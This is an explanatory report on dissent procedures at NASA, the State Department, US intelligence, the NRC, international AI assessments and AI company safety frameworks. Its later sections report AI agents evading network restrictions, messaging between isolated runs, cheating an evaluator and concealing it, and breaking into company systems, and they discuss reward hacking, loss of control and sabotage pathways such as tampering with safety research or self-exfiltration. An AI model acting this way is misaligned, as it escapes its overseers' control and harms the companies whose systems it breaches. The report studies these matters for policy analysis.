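The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam strike for the loss of the shuttle, and called for a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authorities and its protection of dissenting opinions to the Board's report. The technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety and health. They report through a separate chain of command from project managers, so managers under schedule pressure do not control their careers or budgets.

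They also guide staff through the formal dissent process. NASA (2023) describes a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone considers contrary to the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. Until 2020 the agency called it a "Dissenting Opinion". If time allows, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, much as opponents do in an adversarial collaboration. The next level of management decides, and the decision goes into the project's records. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level up to the head of NASA. The rules forbid retribution and require a timely review, but they set no fixed deadline.

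NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, excludes milder disagreements such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." This keeps trivial disputes away from senior managers, but it might discourage an engineer who is worried but unsure. Rocha could not have proved that the wing was damaged, but he would still have qualified because he objected, with good reasons, to the decision not to take pictures.

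Before the shuttle Discovery launched in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still break off parts of the fuel tank. This time the person making the decision, NASA head Michael Griffin, knew about the objection and had to answer it. He overruled them, and they did not appeal because the crew could have waited for rescue on the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely, but one successful flight does not show that the two men were wrong about the risk.

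### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with American foreign policy. The rules also covered staff of USAID, the foreign aid agency whose remaining work the department took over in July 2025. Under the department's long-standing rules, the Policy Planning Staff receives each message and passes it to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation, but they provide no independent panel or appeal, and the disputed policy stays in effect during the review.

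That timetable is too slow for a crisis. On 13 July 2021, 23 American diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days later. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said he had read and answered the message. The day after the diplomats sent it, the government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with Americans, so it is hard to tell how much the message changed.

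The department treats the messages as internal, although some have leaked. In 2023, members of a House of Representatives committee could read the Kabul message only after the committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. This secrecy may encourage diplomats to write frankly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the replies address the objections.

### Dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

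US intelligence agencies record disagreements in the assessment itself. A National Intelligence Estimate is their joint judgment on a question for the president and other senior officials. Current law requires the council that writes these estimates to include individual agencies' alternative views. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for all US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. Only agencies can enter a dissent in an estimate, but an individual analyst who thinks politics has distorted the analysis can go to an ombudsman.

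Congress and the intelligence agencies adopted these rules after a failure that occurred even though agencies had recorded their dissents. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, the agencies finished an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in less than three weeks. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy strong aluminium tubes, which most thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

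The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had the most expertise on centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it accepted that Iraq was restarting the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that broader conclusion as well as the claim about the tubes, arguing that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that the country was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons.

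Both of these dissents appeared in the key judgments at the front, but a third was much easier to miss. The State Department's bureau called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this appeared in an annex about the tubes, some 60 pages after the main passage on uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the dissent had ended up there by accident, partly because the agencies were in a hurry.

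The public saw even less of the disagreement. The CIA's unclassified version mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the Department of Energy and left out the State Department's broader dissent. In January 2003 President George W. Bush repeated the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address. In July, White House officials acknowledged that neither he nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole estimate.

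American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. In 2005, a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. Both dissenting agencies had also wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

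More prominent dissents might not have prevented the war, because the Bush administration had other reasons for it and the agencies disagreed about only part of the case. But officials could treat the majority view as settled because no procedure required the agencies to resolve the dispute over the tubes first. Dissenters were entitled only to have their views printed, so their influence depended on whether anyone read them.

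Like dissenters, the analysts who write an estimate may need protection. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. That judgement undercut one of the Trump administration's legal grounds for deporting alleged members. The assessment included a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. In May the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said she was punishing an unwelcome conclusion.

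### Recording, answering and delaying

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes two kinds of channel for dissent. Some only make sure leaders know about a dissent, while others investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. POGO finds the second kind mostly in agencies where the disagreements are technical. Some agencies also delay a decision until somebody has answered the dissent.

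| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing opinion | NASA formal dissent | State Dissent Channel | Alternative view in an intelligence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Staff who write or review the draft | Employees and contractors | Individual staff | Department employees | An agency |
| Who decides | A senior manager above the signer | Head of the office or region, after a panel review | The next level of management | Policy Planning Staff prepare the reply | Nobody has to rule on it |
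| Time target | 11–15 business days since March 2026 | 11–21 business days since March 2026 | "Timely" | 30–60 working days | None |
| Appeal | None, but staff can file a differing opinion | Yes, for employees | Yes, up to the head of NASA | No | No |
| Publication | If the dissenter asks and management agrees | If the dissenter asks and management agrees | In project records | Internal | In the estimate, usually classified |
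| Protection | Ban on reprisal | Ban on reprisal | Ban on retribution | Ban on retaliation | Ombudsman for analysts |
| Does the decision wait? | Normally | No, the agency has already adopted the position | Usually, if a technical authority objects | No | No |

Recording a dissent is the easiest option, and it leaves a document that investigators and later staff can check. It would have been an improvement in the Columbia case, where Rocha's email never left his office. But in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, recording the dissent did not make the majority respond or busy officials read the annex.

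When an agency is obliged to answer dissent, somebody in authority has to read the objection and give reasons. This works less well when the agency has already acted. An employee who files a differing opinion at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is contesting a position that colleagues have begun to apply, so accepting the objection means admitting a mistake.

A power to delay gives dissenters some influence before a decision is made, and it gives managers who want to publish on time a reason to negotiate before anyone files a form. NASA's version is looser than the NRC's. When a technical authority objects, the two sides should normally resolve the disagreement before the project proceeds, but the project manager may go ahead at risk after informing senior managers on both sides.

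Delaying a decision helps only if waiting is safer than acting. Columbia was already in orbit, so delay would not have helped its crew. Rocha needed someone with the authority to order pictures. Similarly, an employee who thinks an agency is ignoring a danger gains little by holding up a document if the agency would otherwise do nothing. For such cases, a dissent process needs a quick route to someone who can order a test or an emergency measure. The NRC allows for this by having dissenters state on its form for differing opinions whether they see an immediate threat to public health and safety.

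### How often do staff use these channels, and what happens to them?

Staff rarely use the formal routes. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that NRC employees start one of the two processes about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The State Department's channel has typically received a handful of messages a year. Occasionally many people sign a single message, as about 1,000 did in 2017 to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries.

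As with minority reports on scientific panels, a low number of filings could reflect either agreement or fear. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both NRC processes, concluded that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so does not measure success. The review also compared the NRC with NASA, the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the drug company Pfizer. The three other government agencies had no performance measures apart from staff surveys.

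As a result, there is no reliable figure for how often a dissent changes a decision. POGO found few public success stories, while NASA's training slides mention many dissents that led to changes. Both could be right, because an agency that accepts an objection to a draft can revise it before issuing it, and outsiders may never hear about the dispute. Senior NRC managers told Harrison that they would keep the channels even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard.

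Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the NRC's dissent channels from staff, managers and outsiders. They ranged from the independence of reviewers to the effort each case took. The agency's tracking data could confirm only the complaints about slowness, because it recorded little else. An earlier audit by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General had recommended that managers define their expectations for the non-concurrence process and explain them clearly to staff. At the FDA, survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.

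The NRC has published more than most agencies about its employees' fear of retaliation. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in a 2015 survey of NRC staff, only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of someone who met a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that just 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their colleagues would not use the non-concurrence process.

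Lochbaum, who worked for the same advocacy group, concludes that the NRC has a "chilled work environment", in which several people believe that speaking up brings reprisal. The NRC's own study, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that fear of reprisal may keep staff from raising concerns, but the data did not show conclusively that reprisal was widespread. Officials and the staff union knew of about five reports of possible reprisal in three years.

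The survey results are strong evidence that staff fear retaliation, because nearly 80% of staff typically responded to such surveys. They are weaker evidence of how often managers retaliate, since one well-known case can frighten hundreds of people. Staff who had filed dissents would know most about this, but there are too few of them to support firm conclusions. In a 2016 survey of staff who had filed differing opinions, 100% reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledges that this could have been a single respondent.

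The 2018 study defined a "chilling effect" as any perception that management suppresses or punishes differing views, because even exaggerated fear can stop employees from reporting problems. In its 2023 rules, the NRC narrowed the definition to a "reasonable perception". This protects managers from unfounded complaints, but it excludes unreasonable fears, which also keep employees silent.

### Faster answers at the NRC in 2026

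In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to keep any delay caused by a dissent in proportion to the safety significance of the issue, and a 2025 executive order demanded a more efficient agency. According to Nuclear News, non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days, and the NRC's goal for differing opinions was 135, which it did not always meet. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11–15 days for non-concurrences and 11–21 days for differing opinions. The new target for an entire differing-opinion case is shorter than the 30 days that the 2023 rules gave a manager to decide after receiving the panel's report.

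The NRC plans to save time by assigning staff to work full-time on a dissent, checking whether it has already dealt with the issue, and ranking dissents by their importance for safety. In two trial cases, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's top career official, says that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the reviews will remain thorough.

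Dissenters also benefit from quick answers, and managers may come to resent people who use a channel that takes months. Assigning staff full-time is a sensible way to speed it up. The safety ranking is riskier, because the dispute may be about how serious the danger is. If the nine colleagues who put a risk at 1% do the ranking, they may classify the tenth expert's objection as minor and give it the shortest review. The agency could reduce this problem by ranking each dissent as if the dissenter's own estimate were correct. Two trial cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as good as slower ones.

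The new targets apply while the NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats who oversee the agency's budget, counted 27 sets of rule changes under the executive order. One proposed change would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Kaptur and Murray asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion staff had filed about the reforms, and management's response to each, and gave the agency 15 days to reply.

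## How do the international AI assessments treat disagreement?

The experts who write international AI assessments depend on each assessment's own rules for dissent, because they are not employees and cannot use a dissent channel like those at the NRC or NASA. The *International AI Safety Report* began in 2024 with written rules for recording dissent, and at least one adviser used them. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, describes documenting disagreement as part of its job, but its first report does not show where its own members disagree.

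### The 2024 rules cover advisers, not writers

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and published its rules in February 2024. Under the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should state where experts agree, and also "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". To explain why the panel of nine and one disagreed, the writers would have to report not only that "estimates range from 1% to 30%" but also that the tenth expert thinks failures would be harder to contain.

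Other rules cover disagreement inside the project, but only among members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Governments and international organisations nominate these advisers, who comment on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides the text. The advisers then see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, and the Chair cannot prevent this.

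These notes can be much less detailed than the minority opinions that EFSA publishes. The rules do not require dissenters to identify the passage they dispute or give reasons, and nobody has to reply to them.

The rules give no such right to the scientists who write the report or to its senior advisers, so they have no place to object under their own names if they think a chapter is too mild or too alarming. These groups include people with opposing views. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, helped write the 2025 and 2026 reports. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to both, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Recruiting from both camps makes it less likely that a view will be left out when contributors are chosen.

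It is unclear which rules applied to the 2026 report. The 2024 rules cover only the first two publications, the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025, and the government wrote that it should review and update them before any further publications. The UK government hosts the rules on a web page titled *International AI Safety Report* (2024). When officials last updated the page in July 2025, it still linked to the 2024 document and included the statement that the report could note dissenting views.

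In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe a looser process. The writing team had "full discretion" over the content, and the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only". The latter phrase also appears in two short updates from late 2025, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* and *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (both Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 account of the process does not mention notes of dissent, so it is unclear whether an adviser who objected that year was entitled to one.

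The United States had an adviser in January 2025, but the 2026 report does not list it among the countries with nominees. Under the 2024 rules, only advisers could ask for a footnote, so a country without an adviser could not record an objection.

### One adviser's dissent

Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes. Both come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee on the 32-member advisory panel.

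In the first note, Seoighe called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce its influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked that future reports assess the effects of AI on information, education and democracy, and consider regulation as well as technical remedies. He also called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission and asked that future reports cover them.

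The first note is about drafting and the second is about the choice of questions. Neither disputes a finding or an estimate. Dissent over the choice of questions usually goes unrecorded, but Seoighe's objection was published, so readers know that at least one adviser thought the scope too narrow. He did not quote a sentence he wanted changed, and the page contains no reply from the Chair. The page also gives his country beside his name, so it is unclear whether he was speaking for himself or for Ireland.

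The later reports did not add the coverage Seoighe thought was missing. The January 2025 report had no separate section on education or human rights assessments. The 2026 report narrowed the scope further, to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left human rights and other broad concerns to other assessments, including the UN Panel's. Officials who read only the *International AI Safety Report* now learn less about these subjects, though dividing the work this way may be sensible, and the Panel did cover human rights and education in its first report.

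Neither of the two full reports published since then has a section for differing views. As with EFSA's health-claims panel, readers cannot tell whether the advisers agreed or kept quiet. A government's nominee may hesitate to attach the country's name to a complaint.

### Disagreement in the body of the reports

The assessments mostly describe disagreement in the main text, without naming who holds each view, and they have become better at explaining it. The 2024 interim report concluded only that experts had no consensus about how likely the worst risks were or when they might occur. In its conclusion, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two camps, one that thinks such risks are decades away and one that expects severe dangers to public safety within a few years. The 2026 report also explained what the camps disagree about.

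One example is the section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others do not, because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to differing views on what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them.

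The section on jobs is similar. Some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment. Others think wages and employment could fall significantly if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. The writers attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people, and whether enough new kinds of work will appear. They add that disruption would probably come faster if, within a few years, AI agents could reliably manage long, complex projects. This gives readers a specific development to watch for, much as a crux does.

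Both passages meet the 2024 requirement to explain why experts disagree, and the references let readers look up each camp's arguments. However, "some experts" and "others" could describe a panel split nine to one or five to five. The passages also do not show what the contributors themselves think. The 2024 and 2025 reports both say "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2026 report says that contributors "differ on some points". An official cannot tell from these statements whether the contributors disagreed about extinction or about the wording of a paragraph on privacy.

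### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

The UN Panel has a wider remit and fewer rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as resolution 79/325, created the panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution requires an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and allows shorter thematic briefs. It includes no procedure for making decisions or handling disagreement among members.

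In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke attributes this gap to a compromise. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel was run, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a plenary of member governments sets the rules of procedure. The UN Panel has to write its own, although its members mostly meet online and few know UN procedure well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* covers conflicts of interest and the secretariat's role, but does not explain how members settle disagreements.

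In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". The report's disclaimer describes it as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers cannot tell from this caveat how much the members disagreed, since it would be true whether one member disliked one sentence or fifteen rejected a chapter.

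The Panel does describe some disagreements in the wider research. For example, it explains that forecasts of productivity growth differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks AI will create. It also reports that experts disagree about whether certain recent elections are examples of AI-enabled interference.

But the members settled at least one open question too quickly. They cite American research in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 15% relative to others, and Danish data that show almost no effect. They treat the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the American study of overall employment that Bengio and colleagues review also found no effect, so the difference may come from looking at young workers rather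 than all workers. The members could have added this second explanation in a sentence, and a procedure that invited dissent might have led them to do so.

The two reports share several experts, so agreement between them may not be independent confirmation. Yoshua Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other. At least four other members of the UN Panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) have written or advised on editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. Both reports also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. A view that is rare among the shared experts could be missing from both reports.

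### Criticism of the preliminary report

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the point of a scientific panel is to show where they do. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

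The Panel's report does not match its mandate. Its forty members had met only four months earlier and may not have had time to map their disagreements, and they call the report preliminary. But they could have listed the most contested points without resolving them.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk while giving less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. The report only partly supports this complaint. Of the eight headings in its chapter on evidence, only two are mainly about the growing abilities of AI systems and the difficulty of governing them. The others cover topics such as the concentration of AI development in a few firms, unequal access, false information and human rights. However, the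 executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes", so an official who reads only that part may get a different impression.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger underlying point when they note that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a considered judgment or who sat on the Panel. Seoighe raised the same problem about the scope of the 2024 interim report, but as an adviser he had a right to a note, whereas Tucker and colleagues had to make the point from outside.

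Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel relied heavily on evidence from AI developers, including benchmark scores, even though it warned that developers assess their own products. They also want more disclosure about funding and members' interests. The Panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report does not include those declarations. According to Oweke, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

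### Two readings of an incident involving AI agents

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR.

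The incident is directly relevant to the disagreement that Bengio and colleagues described seven months earlier. Some sceptics about loss of control had argued that monitoring would detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. Experts who worry about it can point out that the agents crossed several barriers and tried to conceal their actions. A sceptic can reply that people noticed and stopped the agents, and that agents trained to break into computers were doing roughly what their training had rewarded.

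The Panel's online summary of the brief supports the more worried reading, calling the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a possible route to losing control. It answers the sceptic's first point by noting that stopping these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones. The reply is fair, but the summary does not attribute the reassuring view to anyone or give the argument for it. The brief also explains reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the intended task. This is compatible with both readings, since one side sees reward hacking as an early form of a dangerous tendency and the other sees it as a training fault that engineers can correct.

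Unless each side stated beforehand what kind of incident would change its mind, both can claim that this one confirmed what they already thought.

The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its caution is reasonable, because one incident is a poor basis for a probability. But officials deciding how much to spend on prevention still need some idea of the range, and the members presumably disagree widely about it. Leaving out the disputed number hides how high some of the experts would have put it, as happened with the polar ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report.

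### The Oxford proposal for footnotes and votes

Before the General Assembly adopted its resolution, the political scientists Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a design with explicit rules for dissent in their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Each year, 15 to 20 independent experts would have written a report using material from four working groups, and a council of 40 member states would have reviewed it. Any state could have added a footnote of dissent on its own, much as a country can sign a treaty with reservations about particular paragraphs. Two thirds of the states would have had to agree to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if the council could not reach consensus.

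| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel | Oxford proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the text? | The Chair and the writers | The 40 members | The experts, unless two thirds of the council amend it |
| Who can record a dissent? | Advisers, under the 2024 rules (unclear for 2026) | The resolution does not say | Any state on the council, and the industry or civil society council if its members are unanimous |
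| What do governments do? | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Approve the experts and the annual report |
| How often does it publish? | Yearly since 2024, with two short updates in 2025 | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Yearly, with working-group reports every six months |

Speed is the main argument for voting. United Nations University (2025) points out that AI needs faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and IPBES's at three. An annual report leaves no time for every government to accept every line, and a footnote lets one government object without holding up the rest. But voting would not make the whole process fast, because reviewing drafts takes up much of those longer cycles. Letting the working groups publish preliminary drafts without waiting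 for the council would do more to speed up reporting.

The proposal does less well on independence. If all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a scientific finding against the experts' wishes, and 14 could block the annual report. Any government could record an objection in a footnote without a vote, but the experts could not. If 27 governments deleted the sentence about the tenth expert's 30% estimate, that expert would have no way to object in the report. The industry and civil society councils could each add a footnote, but only if no member of that council blocked it.

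Morse and colleagues partly address this by proposing that the experts include "all credible positions" in their reports, both to make drafting easier and to show how uncertain the evidence is. That would probably get the 30% estimate into the first draft. But the other experts would still decide whether the view is credible, and the proposal would not protect the passage from the council.

They also argue that governments will pay more attention to a report that they have approved. Oweke similarly warns that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. Approval therefore has benefits, but governments can also object publicly without changing the experts' text. They can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year and discuss its report at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

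The General Assembly did not adopt the council. According to the FAQ, the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so the two-thirds rule would now serve no purpose unless governments reopened the resolution. The footnotes could still be useful if the Panel's members, rather than states, had the right to add them.

### What the Panel could change by itself

Tucker and colleagues suggest five reforms, three of which they think the Panel could make without anyone's permission. First, it could publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as a consensus and how members handle minority positions. Second, it could publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation and responses to comments. Third, it could present competing views where no consensus exists, with the evidence for each and a consistent way of expressing confidence.

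Publishing a method would take little time, because the members would have to agree on it only once. It would also give them some protection from governments, since an official who wanted a passage removed would have to explain which rule allowed it.

Detailed records would take more work every year and could make members more cautious. The Panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity, but they still have employers and home governments, and some could suffer for what they say in a meeting. The Panel could publish the arguments for each position and the number of members who supported it, without attributing remarks to individuals. Dissenting members could choose to sign a dissent or be counted anonymously. Readers could not check whether the anonymous dissenters had a financial interest, so the Panel would need to publish every member's declarations, as Tucker and colleagues recommend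 in any case.

Presenting competing views would take longer than writing a single account, but an annual schedule allows for it. The *International AI Safety Report* is a useful precedent. After its writers finished work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models. Bengio explained how the results affected the report's conclusions in a signed note, published with the report in January, without reopening the text or asking 95 other experts to approve each sentence. A dissenting member of the UN Panel could write a note of similar length while the editors prepare the final version. The Panel already publishes its September brief as an unedited version that it intends to update, so it could add a dissent, or a reply to one, after publication.

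The other two reforms depend on governments and the UN secretariat. Tucker and colleagues want full disclosure of donations and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when members must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government can finance a particular output, and they want the Panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat also works on AI policy. The FAQ states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but a formal separation would make this easier for outsiders to verify.

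These changes would barely slow the Panel down, but governments may not agree to them soon, because the original resolution was hard to agree on. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during a review planned for 2027. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The members could adopt their own rule on dissent before then, since the resolution lacks one but does not prohibit it.

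## How do AI companies and their outside evaluators treat disagreement?

Unlike the UN Panel's members, who assess AI systems that other people build, employees of an AI company assess a product that their own employer wants to release. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, note that development teams often have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a higher rating can delay a release or force the company to spend more on safeguards. Technical teams also make subjective judgments when they translate their results for executives, so an engineer's serious doubt can look minor by the time it reaches the person who decides.

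### Who decides whether a model is safe enough to release?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out similar processes. The company lists the abilities it considers most dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. Staff test a new model, then report in writing whether it has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Other people review this work before senior managers or an internal council decide.

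| | Anthropic (version 3, February 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3, September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the assessment? | Internal reviewers, and outside ones in some circumstances | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees | Internal safety councils |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Senior leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | The responsible council |
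| What can an objector do? | Report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Report a breach, or a concern about how the company applies the framework | The framework sets out no procedure |

A threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, so the outcome depends heavily on the burden of proof. Suppose nine testers see a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and a tenth sees a 60% chance. If the company acts only when its staff conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, the nine will prevail. If the company must act unless its staff can rule that out, one tester with a good argument may be enough to trigger action. Anthropic applied this stricter standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definite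 evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, an employee who won an argument about a threshold could trigger specific safeguards or even a pause in training. Version 3 dropped the pledge to pause and relies more on regular public risk reports, so the outcome of such a disagreement depends more on how managers weigh the risk.

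The channels for objections mostly deal with broken rules. If the tenth expert worked at Anthropic and colleagues skipped a required test, the expert could report a breach. But if the colleagues ran every test and concluded that the risk was 1%, while the expert believed it was 30%, there would be no breach to report. OpenAI's wording is somewhat broader, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Yet none of the three frameworks entitles the expert to a written answer from the decision-maker, as the NRC's differing-opinion process does, or to a signed dissent in the published assessment.

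### Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and its two reviews

The most detailed public example of a company inviting criticism of its own risk assessment dates from October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the four-author report with two reviews, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and an external one by METR.

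The report could not affect the release of Opus 4, which had already come out in May. Anthropic presented it as practice for future models. Bowman (2025) recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the report took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

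Bowman and colleagues examined nine ways in which sabotage could begin, such as the model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They gave no number, explaining that they did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability (Anthropic, 2025). This was reasonable, but it makes the reviewers' agreement harder to interpret, because one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

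Both reviewers accepted the conclusion. According to Bowman, the internal team had all the same information, checked the facts and independently analysed many of the results. The team objected to some of the report's framing.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separates disagreement about the conclusion from disagreement about the argument. For each major claim, the reviewers rated the reasoning and the information provided, then stated whether they agreed. They called an objection "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and "critical" if it would probably change the conclusion. They raised nine minor objections, three significant ones and no critical ones.

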